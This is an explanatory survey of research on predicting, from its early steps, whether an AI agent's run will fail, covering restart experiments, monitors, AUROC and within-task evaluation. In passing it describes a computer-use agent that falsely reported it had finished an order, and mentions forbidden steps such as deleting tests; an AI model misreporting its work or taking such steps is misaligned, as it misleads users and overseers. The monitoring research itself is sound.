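# Judging an AI agent's whole run from its early steps when the evidence arrives in a predictable order

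## What does it mean to judge a run before it is finished?

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. The model issues a command, reads the result the computer returns, and issues the next command. A run, or trajectory, is the full sequence of actions and results in one attempt at a task. Runs are long, and many fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) cites failure rates between 41% and 86.7% across seven agent frameworks. Whether a run has succeeded is usually known only at the end, after the agent has spent the time and money. Developers therefore build programs that judge a run from its opening steps, and evaluators look at the results of a batch before the slowest runs have ended.

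The order of an agent's work makes it harder to judge a run before it is finished. A coding agent reads before it edits, so its first twenty steps are a different kind of work from its last twenty. Statisticians face similar problems in clinical trials, where investigators look at the data before the last patient has finished treatment, and in epidemics, where today's case count is missing reports that will arrive next week.

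### One run, step by step

The plotting library matplotlib once had a bug in which wspace and hspace, the two settings for the gaps between subfigures, did nothing unless the user had switched on an automatic layout. In *Added logic to apply wspace and hspace in subfigures without constrained layout*, a volunteer, dswelch (2023), traced the fault to a function that seemed to ignore both settings. *Backport PR #25960 on branch v3.7.x* records the repair that the maintainers eventually accepted, which added 40 lines and deleted three. The bug is now one of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues used to test coding agents. The agent gets the issue and the code, and succeeds if its patch passes a set of tests.

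In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed a failed attempt at this task by the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B. They restarted the agent many times from various points in the run and counted how often it solved the task.

| Step | What happened | Restarts from here that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The agent, having confirmed the bug, reads the SubFigure class | 9 of 32 |
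| 6 | It turns to another class, GridSpec, on the idea that the spacing must be handled there | 0 of 32 |
| 17 | It states this wrong diagnosis in full | 1 of 16 |
| 23 | It edits the code for the first time | |
| 31 | The first explicit sign of failure appears after an edit | |
| 49 | A test run passes | 0 of 16 |
| 57 | The run ends with a patch that does not solve the task | |

The action at step 6 was a harmless file search. Looking in GridSpec was not absurd either, since a reviewer of dswelch's patch had also wondered whether one of GridSpec's methods might help.

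The part of a run up to step t is its prefix, written h_t. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the finished run succeeds and 0 if it fails. A monitor is a program or model that reads a prefix and returns a score, a probability or an alarm. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counts reproducing the failure and checking an edit among the hopeful signs in a prefix, and unsupported edits and repeated browsing among the bad ones, but stresses that the meaning of each depends on the task and the stage. At step 20 of the matplotlib run, the prefix contained a confirmed bug, a good deal of reading and a clearly worded diagnosis, but no edit to check.

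That sequence is typical. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) sorts the turns of such runs into locating the relevant code, reproducing the bug, fixing it, verifying the fix, and a remainder that includes setup. Agents don't always follow this order, because one whose test fails goes back to repairing, as *Kimi-Dev* (2025) describes. But the tendency is strong. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 67,074 runs of one coding agent when each had reached 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Of the runs still going, 87.51% had already executed a test command and only 32.80% had edited any code. More than half had therefore tested code they had not yet changed, and a test at that stage gives information about the bug but not about the repair.

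### Alarms, early stops and interim results

People judge unfinished runs in three rather different settings.

Judging a run before it is finished can mean raising an alarm while the agent works. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses the scores that another model gives after every step, and raises an alarm once they provide strong enough evidence of failure. What to do after an alarm is a separate decision. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) lists stopping the run, retrying with the same model and switching to another one, and notes that the best choice depends on why the run is failing. Retrying helps if the attempt went wrong by bad luck, but does little for an issue that almost every model fails.

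An early judgment can also trigger a rule that ends the run. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models to read an agent's three most recent actions and their results every three steps from step 5. The run ends when the failure score reaches a fixed threshold, so in live use nobody learns how it would have turned out. *EarlyEval* (2026) applies early prediction to benchmarks to save the cost of running every attempt to its end. It uses one predictor for success and one for failure, and both re-score the run at every step.

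In the remaining setting, a whole batch of runs is judged before all of them have finished. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) maintains Inspect, a program for running evaluations, and its documentation page *Control Channel* shows an evaluation with 12 of 40 samples complete and three running. If a user asks for results at that point, Inspect briefly pauses each running sample at its next call to the model, scores the work so far, lets the sample continue, and combines these scores with the final scores of the finished samples. UK AISI labels the results interim, because scores of running samples "describe a moment mid-run". The user can also ask for an average over finished samples only, but those will tend to be the short ones. According to earlier work that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues summarise, a given agent's failed runs are longer than its successful ones, and where that holds,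 the early average overstates the agent's performance.

A false alarm may only take up someone's attention, whereas a mistaken stop ends a run that would have succeeded. An interim average can mislead even if the evaluator has scored every finished run correctly.

### Success, frequency and forbidden steps

What the judge wants to know also matters. Often the question is whether this run will succeed, which is a question about Y, an event that does not happen until the run ends.

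Someone else may want to know how often something happens over the whole run, such as how many commands fail or what share of steps goes into testing. The order of the work directly distorts estimates of this kind when they are made from early steps. The matplotlib agent made its first edit at step 23, so an observer who estimated its rate of editing from the first 22 steps would have got zero.

A safety team may instead ask whether the agent ever takes a forbidden step, such as deleting a test or reading a file outside the project. Once it does, the answer is yes, regardless of what follows. Until then, the question stays open because the agent may still take such a step later. By contrast, a bad mistake at step 10 doesn't rule out success, because the agent can correct it at step 30.

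A method that serves one of these purposes can fail at another. A well-calibrated forecast of success does not estimate how often suspicious steps occur, and a low rate of suspicious steps is not enough for someone who cannot tolerate any.

### The chance of success from here

For someone who wants to know about success, the natural target is the probability that the run will succeed if the same agent carries on from its present position. In symbols,

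q_t = P(Y = 1 | h_t).

Shen and colleagues call this quantity the prefix value, V(h_t), and also condition it on the remaining budget, since their agent may take at most 100 steps. It equals the agent's ordinary pass rate on the task before the first step and is 1 or 0 after the last. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, explain q_t in practical terms as the fraction of completions that succeed when many are re-rolled from the same prefix. An agent's stated confidence in its own work is a different number and may be far from q_t.

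The restarts in the matplotlib run give estimates of q_t. Shen and colleagues replayed the recorded commands to return the computer to its earlier state, gave the agent its own message history and let it continue. The agent succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts (28%) from step 5 and in none of 32 from step 6. The true chance at step 6 could still have been as high as about 8%, by the one-sided 95% bound they use elsewhere in the study, and one restart from step 17 did succeed. The estimates also apply only to this agent and this budget. A stronger model might have recovered easily from the same prefix.

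The main reason to prefer q_t to a score for the quality of the work so far is that deciding whether to continue or restart means comparing each option's chance of success. That chance is q_t for continuing, and for restarting it is the chance that a new run succeeds within the remaining steps. A quality score doesn't fit into this comparison, because the agent may blunder and recover, or write tidy code based on a wrong diagnosis. Also, no other forecast based on the same prefix has a lower expected squared error than q_t. If the only aim is to pick the most promising of several unfinished attempts at one task, Yao and colleagues note that a monitor need only put the attempts in the right order.

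The value of q_t can rise and fall as the agent finds things out, but nobody who knows the prefix can predict which way it will move on average. Take an invented run of four steps:

| Step | q before the step | Possible values after it | Average of those values | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read | 0.50 | 0.70 or 0.30, equally likely | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 2. Diagnose | 0.70 | 0.80 (chance 3/4) or 0.40 (chance 1/4) | 0.70 | 0.40 |
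| 3. Edit | 0.40 | 0.60 or 0.20, equally likely | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 4. Test | 0.60 | 1 (chance 0.6) or 0 (chance 0.4) | 0.60 | 1 |

The agent found the right file, misread the problem, half corrected itself while editing and then passed. Its chance of success went from 0.50 to 0.70, down to 0.40, up to 0.60 and finally to 1. Yet in every row the average of the possible next values equals the current value. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The proof takes one line, because averaging the later probabilities over everything that might happen in the next step gives back the present one:

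E[q_{t+1} | h_t] = E[P(Y = 1 | h_{t+1}) | h_t] = P(Y = 1 | h_t) = q_t.

When an agent works in a known order and none of its runs has a passing test by step 10, the lack of one at that step gives no new information and should not change q_t. A monitor whose scores fall during the reading phase of every run and recover once testing begins is not tracking q_t. Checking for this requires looking at all the runs, because q_t must end at zero in those that fail, so a chart of failed runs alone will slope downward even if every value is correct.

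### Counting the mistakes

A false stop is the ending of a run that would have succeeded. Liang and colleagues call it a false kill, and other researchers speak of false alarms or false aborts. A missed failure is a failing run that the monitor lets through to the end. To count both, one must know how the stopped runs would have ended, and Liang and colleagues managed this by replaying complete runs and noting where each monitor would have intervened. On 425 runs from SWE-bench Verified, 306 of them successful and 119 failed, their percentages come to these counts for StopLoss and for a general-purpose model, GPT-5.6 Terra, that judged the same excerpts:

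| Monitor | False stops | Successes kept | Failures stopped | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StopLoss | 3 | 303 | 6 | 113 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 32 | 274 | 29 | 90 |

StopLoss ended only 1% of the successful runs, but three of the nine runs it stopped would have succeeded, so a third of its stops were mistakes. Either percentage alone gives a lopsided idea of the monitor. Both count whole runs, so a successful run that passes ten checks and is stopped at the eleventh counts as a false stop, just as if it had been stopped at the first.

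The AUROC, the usual summary of a monitor's skill, does not depend on a threshold. It is the share of all possible pairs of one failed and one successful run in which the monitor gave the failed run the higher risk score, with ties counting as half. For example, if two failed runs score 0.8 and 0.4, and three successful runs score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, only one of the six pairs is in the wrong order (0.4 and 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

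AUROC depends only on the order of the monitor's scores. Halving every score would leave it at 0.83, although the new scores would mean something quite different as probabilities. AUROC also doesn't determine the number of false stops. On a variant of AUROC that compares prefixes of similar accumulated cost, StopLoss scored 0.622 and GPT-5.6 Terra 0.623, but one made 3 false stops and the other 32. Liang and colleagues had set both thresholds to stop at most 5% of successful runs in a separate calibration set.

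The AUROC also depends on which runs are paired. In an example from Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, a score that reflects only which of two tasks is harder has an AUROC of 0.90 across all runs of both tasks, but exactly 0.50 among runs of the same task. The within-task AUROC therefore uses only pairs of runs by the same model on the same task.

### Looking too often and looking too early

A monitor that checks after every step has many chances to raise a false alarm on a run that will succeed. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore define the false alarm rate as the probability that a successful run triggers an alarm at any step. The remedy is to set an alarm threshold that accounts for the number of checks.

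The early steps of a run are also a poor sample of the whole. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that a research agent's low confidence midway through a run often means little, because the agent may drop one line of search and take up another. To account for this, the judge has to know what evidence normally arrives by a given step and how much is still to come, rather than just apply a stricter threshold. Epidemiologists do something similar when they correct today's case count for late reports.

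Unrepresentative early evidence and repeated checking are separate problems. Suppose a monitor checks the matplotlib run only once, at step 20. Repeated checking cannot mislead it, but the first 20 steps contain no edit and no test of one. Suppose instead that someone shuffles the 57 steps of the finished run and shows them to the monitor one at a time, with a verdict after each. The steps shown so far are always a fair sample of the run, but the monitor still has 57 opportunities to raise a false alarm.

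## When in a run is its outcome decided, and when does that become visible?

In the matplotlib run, the agent's chance of success dropped sharply at step 6, but the first explicit sign of failure came only at step 31. A monitor that waited for such a sign would have kept watching for 25 steps while this agent had almost no chance of succeeding.

*Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, marks three steps in a failed run: the decisive error, the step after which the agent never recovers, and the first observable sign of trouble. In one example these are steps 4, 7 and 14. The marks come from reading finished runs, so they depend on hindsight. Shen and colleagues instead measured where the agent's chances of success fell, using restarts like those in the matplotlib example.

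### Measuring where an agent loses the task

The measurement starts from the prefix value V(h_t), the agent's chance of success from h_t. The value drop at step t is

Δ_t = V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t).

In a failed run, the chance of success starts at the agent's ordinary pass rate on the task, p, and ends at zero, so the drops across all steps add up to p. Dividing a step's drop by p gives that step's share of the loss. A negative share means the run partly recovered at that step.

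Shen and colleagues call the step with the largest drop in value, V, the decisive step. Their point of no return is the first step from which the upper 95% confidence bound on V stays below 15% until the end of the run. The name is a little strong, because an agent past that point may still have a several percent chance of succeeding. A failure is a cliff if a single drop makes up at least half of the total loss, and an erosion otherwise.

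Many failed runs can't be studied this way. The researchers ran Qwen3.6-27B eight times on each of 150 SWE-bench Verified tasks. It solved 77 tasks every time and never solved 28. On those 28, it had no chance of success to lose during a run, so the researchers took failed runs only from the 21 tasks with two to six successes. They dropped about a quarter of these runs because their commands printed random values, which made exact replay impossible, and 47 runs remained.

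Restarting many times from every step would have cost too much, so they concentrated the restarts where the value seemed to change:

1. They made eight restarts from the beginning of the run, from every fifth step up to step 50, from every tenth step after that, and from the last step but one.
2. Where neighbouring estimates differed by at least 0.25, they tried the midpoint and kept halving the gap, for up to three gaps per run.
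3. They raised the number of restarts on both sides of the largest drop they had pinned down to 32.
4. To certify a point of no return, they made 24 restarts from a step. No successes in 24 gives an upper bound of 10%, which is low enough, but a single success gives 19%.
5. They made at least 16 restarts just before and just after each step that an AI judge had labelled as the first mistake.

This took 15,576 restarts, or 331 per run on average. Random noise makes a curve wobble, and each wobble looks like a small loss followed by a recovery. The decisive step was therefore found by fitting each run with a curve that could fall or stay level but never rise.

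The decisive step came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came at or before the agent's first edit. Reads made up 81% of decisive steps and 75% of all steps, so a read was only slightly more likely to be decisive than the average step. The agent seems to go wrong when it interprets what it has read. For example, the restarts from step 6 of the matplotlib run inherited no changed files, only the agent's idea about GridSpec.

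Only 17 of the failures were cliffs, and 30 were erosions. The point of no return followed the decisive step by a median of two steps on cliffs and 13 on erosions. In one erosion, which involved a bug in the mathematics library SymPy, six of eight restarts from step 5 succeeded. The agent then got the idea that a function called cancel() was producing the invalid values. Its chances fell gradually over the next twenty steps or so, without any single action ruining the run, until it reached the point of no return at step 28.

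An agent's chance of success can also recover during a run. In one failed run on a task from the web framework Django, two of eight restarts from step 60 succeeded, as did all eight from step 70. The original run then went wrong again near its limit of 100 steps. A pessimistic forecast would have been reasonable at step 60 but out of date by step 70.

### How far to trust the curves

The exact position of a decisive step is uncertain. When Shen and colleagues simulated their own procedure on the fitted curves, it recovered the right step in only 28% of trials and came within three steps in 47%. Often, several small drops could each be the decisive step. In two runs, the certified point of no return is step 0, before the agent had done anything, although the same agent had solved both tasks in two of its eight ordinary attempts.

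The general finding that losses come early is better supported. The researchers repeated the study with a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, and found that across 60 failed runs, the median decisive step came 27% of the way through the run. But nine of those runs were lost only at the last step, and more than half of the restarts ran out of steps.

The shrinking budget also affects the curves. A restart from step 80 has only 20 steps left, so a low value there may mean either that the agent is on the wrong track or that it has too few steps left to finish. To tell these apart, the researchers gave the agent a fresh 100 steps at every restart point in ten of the runs. The decisive step stayed within three steps of its earlier position in six runs and moved later in the other four. In the matplotlib run, one of those four, the largest drop moved from step 6 to step 41. This check used only eight restarts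 per point on a task the agent rarely solves, so one or two lucky successes could have shifted the result. Still, it makes step 6 a less certain turning point than the 32 restarts on each side of it suggest.

The study also covers only failed runs. It cannot tell us when a successful agent secures its success.

### What judges mark as the first mistake

Most research on failed runs locates the fault by asking a person or a model to read the record. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark the first mistake in 2,518 runs. They counted a thought or action as a mistake if it committed the agent to something wrong, given the evidence it had at the time, and led it away from any path to a solution. Two annotators agreed fairly well on the step, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).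 Models did much worse, with the best of six judges finding the human-marked step in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs.

Shen and colleagues gave the same instructions to four OpenAI models and compared the answers with their curves. They also mixed in ten successful runs without telling the judges. Claude Opus 5.5 and one human annotator labelled a smaller set using the same definition but a different procedure.

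| Judge | Named the decisive step | Labelled steps tested that showed no drop | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 of 47 | 30 of 46 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 of 47 | 30 of 46 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 of 47 | 21 of 36 | 4 of 10 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0 of 47 | 26 of 34 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 of 30 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 10 |
| Human annotator | 2 of 30 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

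The four OpenAI judges gave 188 answers on the failed runs, and only seven named the decisive step. In 26 answers, the judge found no mistake. Another 67 labelled a step that was too early, and 88 labelled one that was too late, including 43 after the point of no return. For 66% of the labels, the agent's chance of success did not fall at the labelled step. All four judges read the whole of one run on the machine-learning library scikit-learn and found no mistake, although the agent's estimated chance of success went from 100% at the start to zero at step 19 of 47.

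The figure of seven in 188 understates how well the judges did, because repeating the restart procedure would often pick a different decisive step. The two GPT-6 judges came within three steps of the decisive one in 32% of runs. The steps they chose and the neighbouring ones accounted for 16% of the loss, compared with 4% for a random choice. The finding that most labelled steps show no drop is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on finding the decisive step. Even so, it is easy to miss a small drop with 16 restarts on each side.

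The definitions also don't match, because Rahman and colleagues exclude passive reads from mistakes, while most decisive steps are reads. An annotator who passes over the file search at step 6 has therefore followed the instructions correctly. Agents also went on to solve the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake by their definition. A first-mistake label can therefore be a fair criticism of the agent's work but a poor predictor of whether the run will fail. When Shen and colleagues tested restart rules on their curves, restarting at the judges' labels did not raise the expected success rate.

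Flagging an error in a successful run is harder to justify, because the instructions were to find an error that contributes to a wrong outcome or prevents a correct one. But ten runs is a small sample, and the two GPT-6 judges gave the same answer on 52 of 57 runs, so together they provide little more evidence than one judge would. Human readers and Claude Opus 5.5 seldom flagged a successful run but were no better at finding the drop.

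### How long a fault stays hidden

Of the 47 failed coding runs, 40 produced an explicit failure signal after the first edit, such as a failing test or an error message. In Shen and colleagues' run-by-run figures, the decisive step came before that signal in 32 of the 40, and the median lag between the two over all 40 was 23 steps. Their definition lengthens the lag somewhat because it excludes error messages that appear before the first edit. The other seven runs gave no such signal, and the agent usually just submitted a patch that didn't work.

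Computer-use agents, which operate ordinary desktop programs, have similar delays. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 619 failures to their root causes and found that the errors became visible a median of 17 steps later. In one case, a user asked for their usual order from the restaurant chain Sweetgreen. The agent failed to open the order history at step 3 but carried on. The error became visible at step 43, when the agent wrongly reported that it had finished. By then it could no longer see the screen from step 3, because the set-up kept only the 20 most recent screenshots.

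A fault can also be visible in the record without any agent acting on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the mistaken belief appeared in the record before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An outside monitor might have acted on that evidence.

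These timings depend on the annotators' judgement, which varies. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), pairs of people who read the same failed run agreed on the exact root-cause step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs chose steps more than 20 apart. A typical delay of about 20 steps is plausible, but the timing for any one run is much less reliable.

How early an observer can recognize the outcome also depends on what the observer knows. *EarlyEval* describes a successful 45-step coding run in which the agent made its only change to the source code, a one-line fix, at step 23. An observer who had the correct solution could have declared success at that step, but a monitor without it would have had to wait for convincing tests or judge the fix on its merits.

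### Research agents that change direction

Deep-research agents answer difficult questions by searching the web and reading pages. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues tested how early such an agent's uncertainty predicts failure. They ran five open-weight models on questions from BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart, and the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam. Each model attempted each question eight times, with at most 80 tool calls per attempt.

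At every step the model gave a confidence score from 0 to 100. The researchers also computed four measures from the probabilities the model gave to its own words, including perplexity, which is high when those probabilities are low. They calculated the AUROC of each signal at eleven points in the run. Each point was set as a share of the run's final length, which is unknown until the run ends.

Halfway through a run, no signal had a mean AUROC above 0.60 across the 15 combinations of model and question set. Ninety percent of the way through, all were still below 0.70. At completion, stated confidence reached 0.85. Using the lowest confidence stated so far raised the halfway AUROC only to 0.62, and classifiers that combined five signals did no better than confidence alone.

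A score of 0.60 is of little practical use. A monitor that flagged every run with a confidence below 90 at the halfway point would have caught 96% of the failures. But only 64% of the runs it flagged failed, compared with 62% of all runs.

This pattern doesn't seem to be due to the wording of the question. In the main experiment, the model rated how likely its next action was to find relevant information, not how likely the run was to succeed. Li and colleagues also tried two prompts about the final answer with one of the models, and the signal was again weak early on and rose sharply near the end.

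Their explanation is path switching, in which an agent drops one line of search and starts another. In one BrowseComp run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for ones who had taught a Nobel laureate, and then combined the two clues. Its confidence fell from 70 to 55 during these searches, which it then abandoned. At the next step it found the right man, Francis L. Bartels, and its confidence rose to 85 and then to 95.

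Such switches are common. Phrases like "let me try a different approach" appear at least once in 86.8% of BrowseComp runs, 69.7% of runs on the Chinese questions and 36.9% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam. The averages were 8.5, 4.7 and 1.3 switches per run. A check against 200 hand-annotated runs showed that searching for these phrases almost never reports a false switch but misses about a quarter of the real ones, so the true numbers are probably higher.

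Confidence predicted correctness better after the agent's last detected switch in direction, as expected if switching makes early confidence obsolete. In the five steps before that switch, the rank correlation between confidence and a correct answer stayed between -0.15 and 0.15, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Five steps after the switch, the correlation had risen to between 0.3 and 0.5.

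Hard questions could produce this pattern by themselves, by causing more switches and also making confidence less reliable. The researchers therefore split one model's BrowseComp runs by how often it solved each question:

| Questions | AUROC just before the last switch | AUROC five steps after it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.490 | 0.742 |
| Medium | 0.539 | 0.821 |
| Easy | 0.567 | 0.766 |

The rise appears in every group, so difficulty alone can't explain it. But the later steps are also closer to the end of the run, where confidence becomes more informative anyway, and the comparison doesn't separate that effect from the effect of the switch. A live monitor also can't determine whether the latest switch is the last one. Li and colleagues recommend waiting for the final answer, and in their tests, retrying after a low-confidence answer worked better than intervening midway.

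### Undecided or unreadable?

Coding agents usually suffer the largest drop in their chance of success early in a run, yet research agents' uncertainty is a weak predictor of failure until late. Both findings can hold because restarts measure how settled the outcome is, while AUROC measures how well a signal ranks failed runs above successful ones.

A low score partway through a run can mean either that the outcome is still undecided or that it is largely settled but the monitor fails to detect the evidence. Suppose that, halfway through, every run has a 50% chance of success. No monitor can then do better than an AUROC of 0.50, because no run is more likely to succeed than any other. Now suppose that half the runs have a 90% chance and the other half 10%. A monitor that could tell the two groups apart would reach 0.90, but one that relied on an irrelevant signal would still score 0.50.

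A better monitor would help if the outcome is settled but unreadable, but if it is still undecided, the only option is to wait. Li and colleagues did not restart their agents from intermediate steps, so their results cannot show how many runs were in each state. Frequent switching suggests that many were still undecided at the halfway point, since an agent that abandons a search loses little except time.

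The unfinished runs did contain some evidence of their outcome, though. In a small additional test, a second model read GLM-4.7's unfinished BrowseComp runs and looked for signs such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, its AUROC was 0.680, compared with 0.560 for the agent's own confidence on the same runs. At completion, the agent's confidence was the better signal, with an AUROC of 0.933 compared with 0.806 for the second model.

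Confidence is also more informative in coding. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the confidence that three models stated halfway through a run predicted its outcome with an AUROC between 0.655 and 0.781. Agents switched direction in only half of the runs, about twice per run on average. Li and colleagues suggest that commands change files and so limit what the agent can do later, whereas a web search changes nothing. That may be part of the reason, but most of the decisive steps in the coding runs that Shen and colleagues restarted changed no files. An agent can apparently commit itself just by adopting a diagnosis and working from it.

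Shen and colleagues kept only tasks that their agent sometimes solved, while Li and colleagues pooled questions of every difficulty. Pooling should have made prediction easier, because any signal that reflects a question's difficulty then helps predict the outcome, but the early scores were still low.

In some settings, early prediction works much better. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) uses probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations rather than its text. In TextCraft, a text-based crafting game, a probe on Qwen-2.5-7B predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.86 after a single round. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, a probe on Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.591 after one round to 0.896 after three, but one on Llama-3.2-3B started near chance. These are small models doing much shorter tasks than repairing a software library. A high score after one round may also depend a good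 deal on the task itself, since the agent has barely begun to act. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore ask how much of a monitor's predictive power remains when it has to compare runs of the same task.

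## Do early monitors recognise a failing run or only a hard task?

An agent attempted two tasks from the web framework Django ten times each. It solved django-10914 nine times and django-10973 once. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues imagine a predictor that uses no information from the run itself and scores each run by its task's failure rate, 0.1 for the first task and 0.9 for the second. Its AUROC across all 20 runs is 0.90.

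The runs include ten failures and ten successes, which make 100 pairs of one failed and one successful run:

| Failed run from | Successful run from | Pairs | Predictor's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| django-10973 | django-10914 | 81 | Right |
| django-10914 | django-10973 | 1 | Wrong |
| django-10914 | django-10914 | 9 | Tie |
| django-10973 | django-10973 | 9 | Tie |

The 81 correct pairs and half of the 18 ties add up to 90 out of 100. Every tie is between two runs of the same task, so the within-task AUROC is 0.50. The predictor would help someone choose which task to attempt, but it could not identify the one attempt at django-10973 that will succeed.

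Each failure rate here includes the run being scored, which gives the predictor a small unfair advantage. If it used only the other nine attempts, its AUROC would be 0.81, but it would get every same-task pair wrong. For example, the one failed attempt at django-10914 would get a failure rate of 0, because the other nine succeeded, while each successful attempt would get a rate of one in nine. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) points out that this way of calculating the rate automatically gives a within-task AUROC of 0. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore leave out the scored run when they compare across tasks, and use the plain failure rate within a task.

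Any AUROC calculated over several tasks splits into two parts:

A_pool = w A_within + (1 − w) A_cross.

A_pool is the AUROC over all pairs, A_within is the within-task AUROC, and A_cross covers the remaining pairs. The weight w is the share of pairs that come from the same model and task. If P_u and N_u are the numbers of failed and successful runs for model–task combination u, then

w = Σ P_u N_u / (Σ P_u × Σ N_u).

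In the Django example, w is 18/100 and A_cross is 81/82, or 0.988, which gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

With only two tasks, w is fairly large. The number of same-task pairs grows in proportion to the number of tasks, while the total number of pairs grows with its square. If each of K tasks has the same number of attempts and fails half the time, w is 1/K. It is usually smaller in practice, because a task that always fails or always succeeds provides no same-task pairs. A set of 67,074 runs on the software benchmark SWE-rebench has 38,576 same-task pairs out of about 1.1 billion.

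If a monitor's within-task AUROC on those runs rose from 0.5 to 1 while its cross-task AUROC stayed the same, its pooled AUROC would rise by less than 0.00002. A monitor that could recognise a failing run would also do better on cross-task pairs, so a high pooled score may reflect that skill. It may equally reflect knowledge of which tasks are hard, and we can't tell which from the pooled score alone.

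### Repeated attempts at the same task

Measuring within-task AUROC requires a model that attempts the same task several times with mixed results. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found such data in four public sources, one of which covers two models separately:

| Source | Runs | Tasks | Models | Model–task combinations with both outcomes | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 80,036 | 3,591 | Three Llama 3 models | 22.0% | 0.00025 |
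| SWE-rebench | 67,074 | 6,306 | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 27.6% | 0.000034 |
| LiveClawBench | 6,834 | 134 | 17 models | 21.9% | 0.000088 |
| Latent Programming Horizons | 5,000 | 500 | Laguna-XS.2 | 40.6% | 0.00068 |
| Latent Programming Horizons | 5,000 | 500 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 34.8% | |

All are coding data except LiveClawBench, which covers assistant tasks in ten domains.

A predictor given only the model's failure rate on its other attempts at a task reaches a pooled AUROC of 0.945 on the SWE-agent runs and 0.974 on SWE-rebench. That history doesn't exist for a new task. With only the issue text and repository name, the scores fall to 0.598 and 0.616. On LiveClawBench, however, the benchmark's own labels for each task's difficulty tier and domain give an AUROC of 0.826. On the customer-service tasks in τ²-bench, the failure rate of the other attempts gives a median AUROC of 0.855 across 18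 combinations of domain, model and agent set-up.

The researchers then trained classifiers on the opening turns of each run, using features such as message lengths, errors, repeated actions and the variety of tools. On the SWE-agent data, the classifiers improved as they saw more turns:

| Turns seen | Runs that got this far | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79,929 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
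| 5 | 77,951 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 63,657 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 35,554 | 0.746 | 0.653 |

On SWE-rebench, the within-task AUROC showed no such improvement. It stayed between 0.494 and 0.501 from two turns to twenty, while the pooled score was always at least 0.66. The choice of features doesn't seem to explain the difference, because using the SWE-rebench features on the SWE-agent runs changed the results by at most 0.035. On LiveClawBench, the classifiers scored between 0.732 and 0.752 overall but only 0.498 to 0.542 within task.

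### Checkpoints that give away the ending

A monitor that reads the first quarter of every run can work out each run's final length by counting turns, since it sees five turns of a 20-turn run and 20 turns of an 80-turn run. If the agent's failed runs tend to be longer than its successful ones, the monitor can use that length to help predict failure. A live monitor can't do this, because nobody knows during a run when a quarter of it has passed.

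To measure the effect, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt Automata, a monitor by Cho and colleagues that converts each run into a path through a small set of activity states. The rebuilt monitor had an AUROC of 0.6297 at the 25% point of each run. Its AUROC was 0.5658 after a fixed number of turns, similar to the number it had seen at the 25% point, and 0.5710 after a fixed number of tokens. The run's final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.6138. About half of the monitor's improvement over chance (0.5) at the 25% point therefore seems to have come from knowing how long the run would be.

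Setting checkpoints at fixed numbers of turns or tokens removes this leak. Li and colleagues, who studied research agents, set theirs at percentages of the run. This leak would normally make early prediction look better than it is, yet their halfway scores were still low.

Fixed turn counts have a different problem, because later checkpoints include only the runs that lasted that long. More than half of the SWE-agent runs had ended before turn 20, so the last row of the table covers a different group of runs from the first. The rise from 0.517 to 0.653 could mean that evidence accumulates as an agent works, or just that the long runs are easier to tell apart.

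To separate these explanations, the researchers took the 63,657 runs that reached at least ten turns and scored them at every earlier checkpoint. The within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so evidence does accumulate, at least up to turn ten. The result for turn 20 has no such check. A fixed cohort also can't show how well a live monitor would do at turn one, because nobody knows then which runs will reach turn ten.

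### Published monitors and hidden states

To check whether the weak early results were due to poor classifiers, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested monitors that other groups had designed. Their version of Automata scored 0.806 on complete SWE-agent runs, close to the published 0.799, so the reconstruction seems sound. After one turn, the reconstruction scored 0.565 overall and 0.507 within task.

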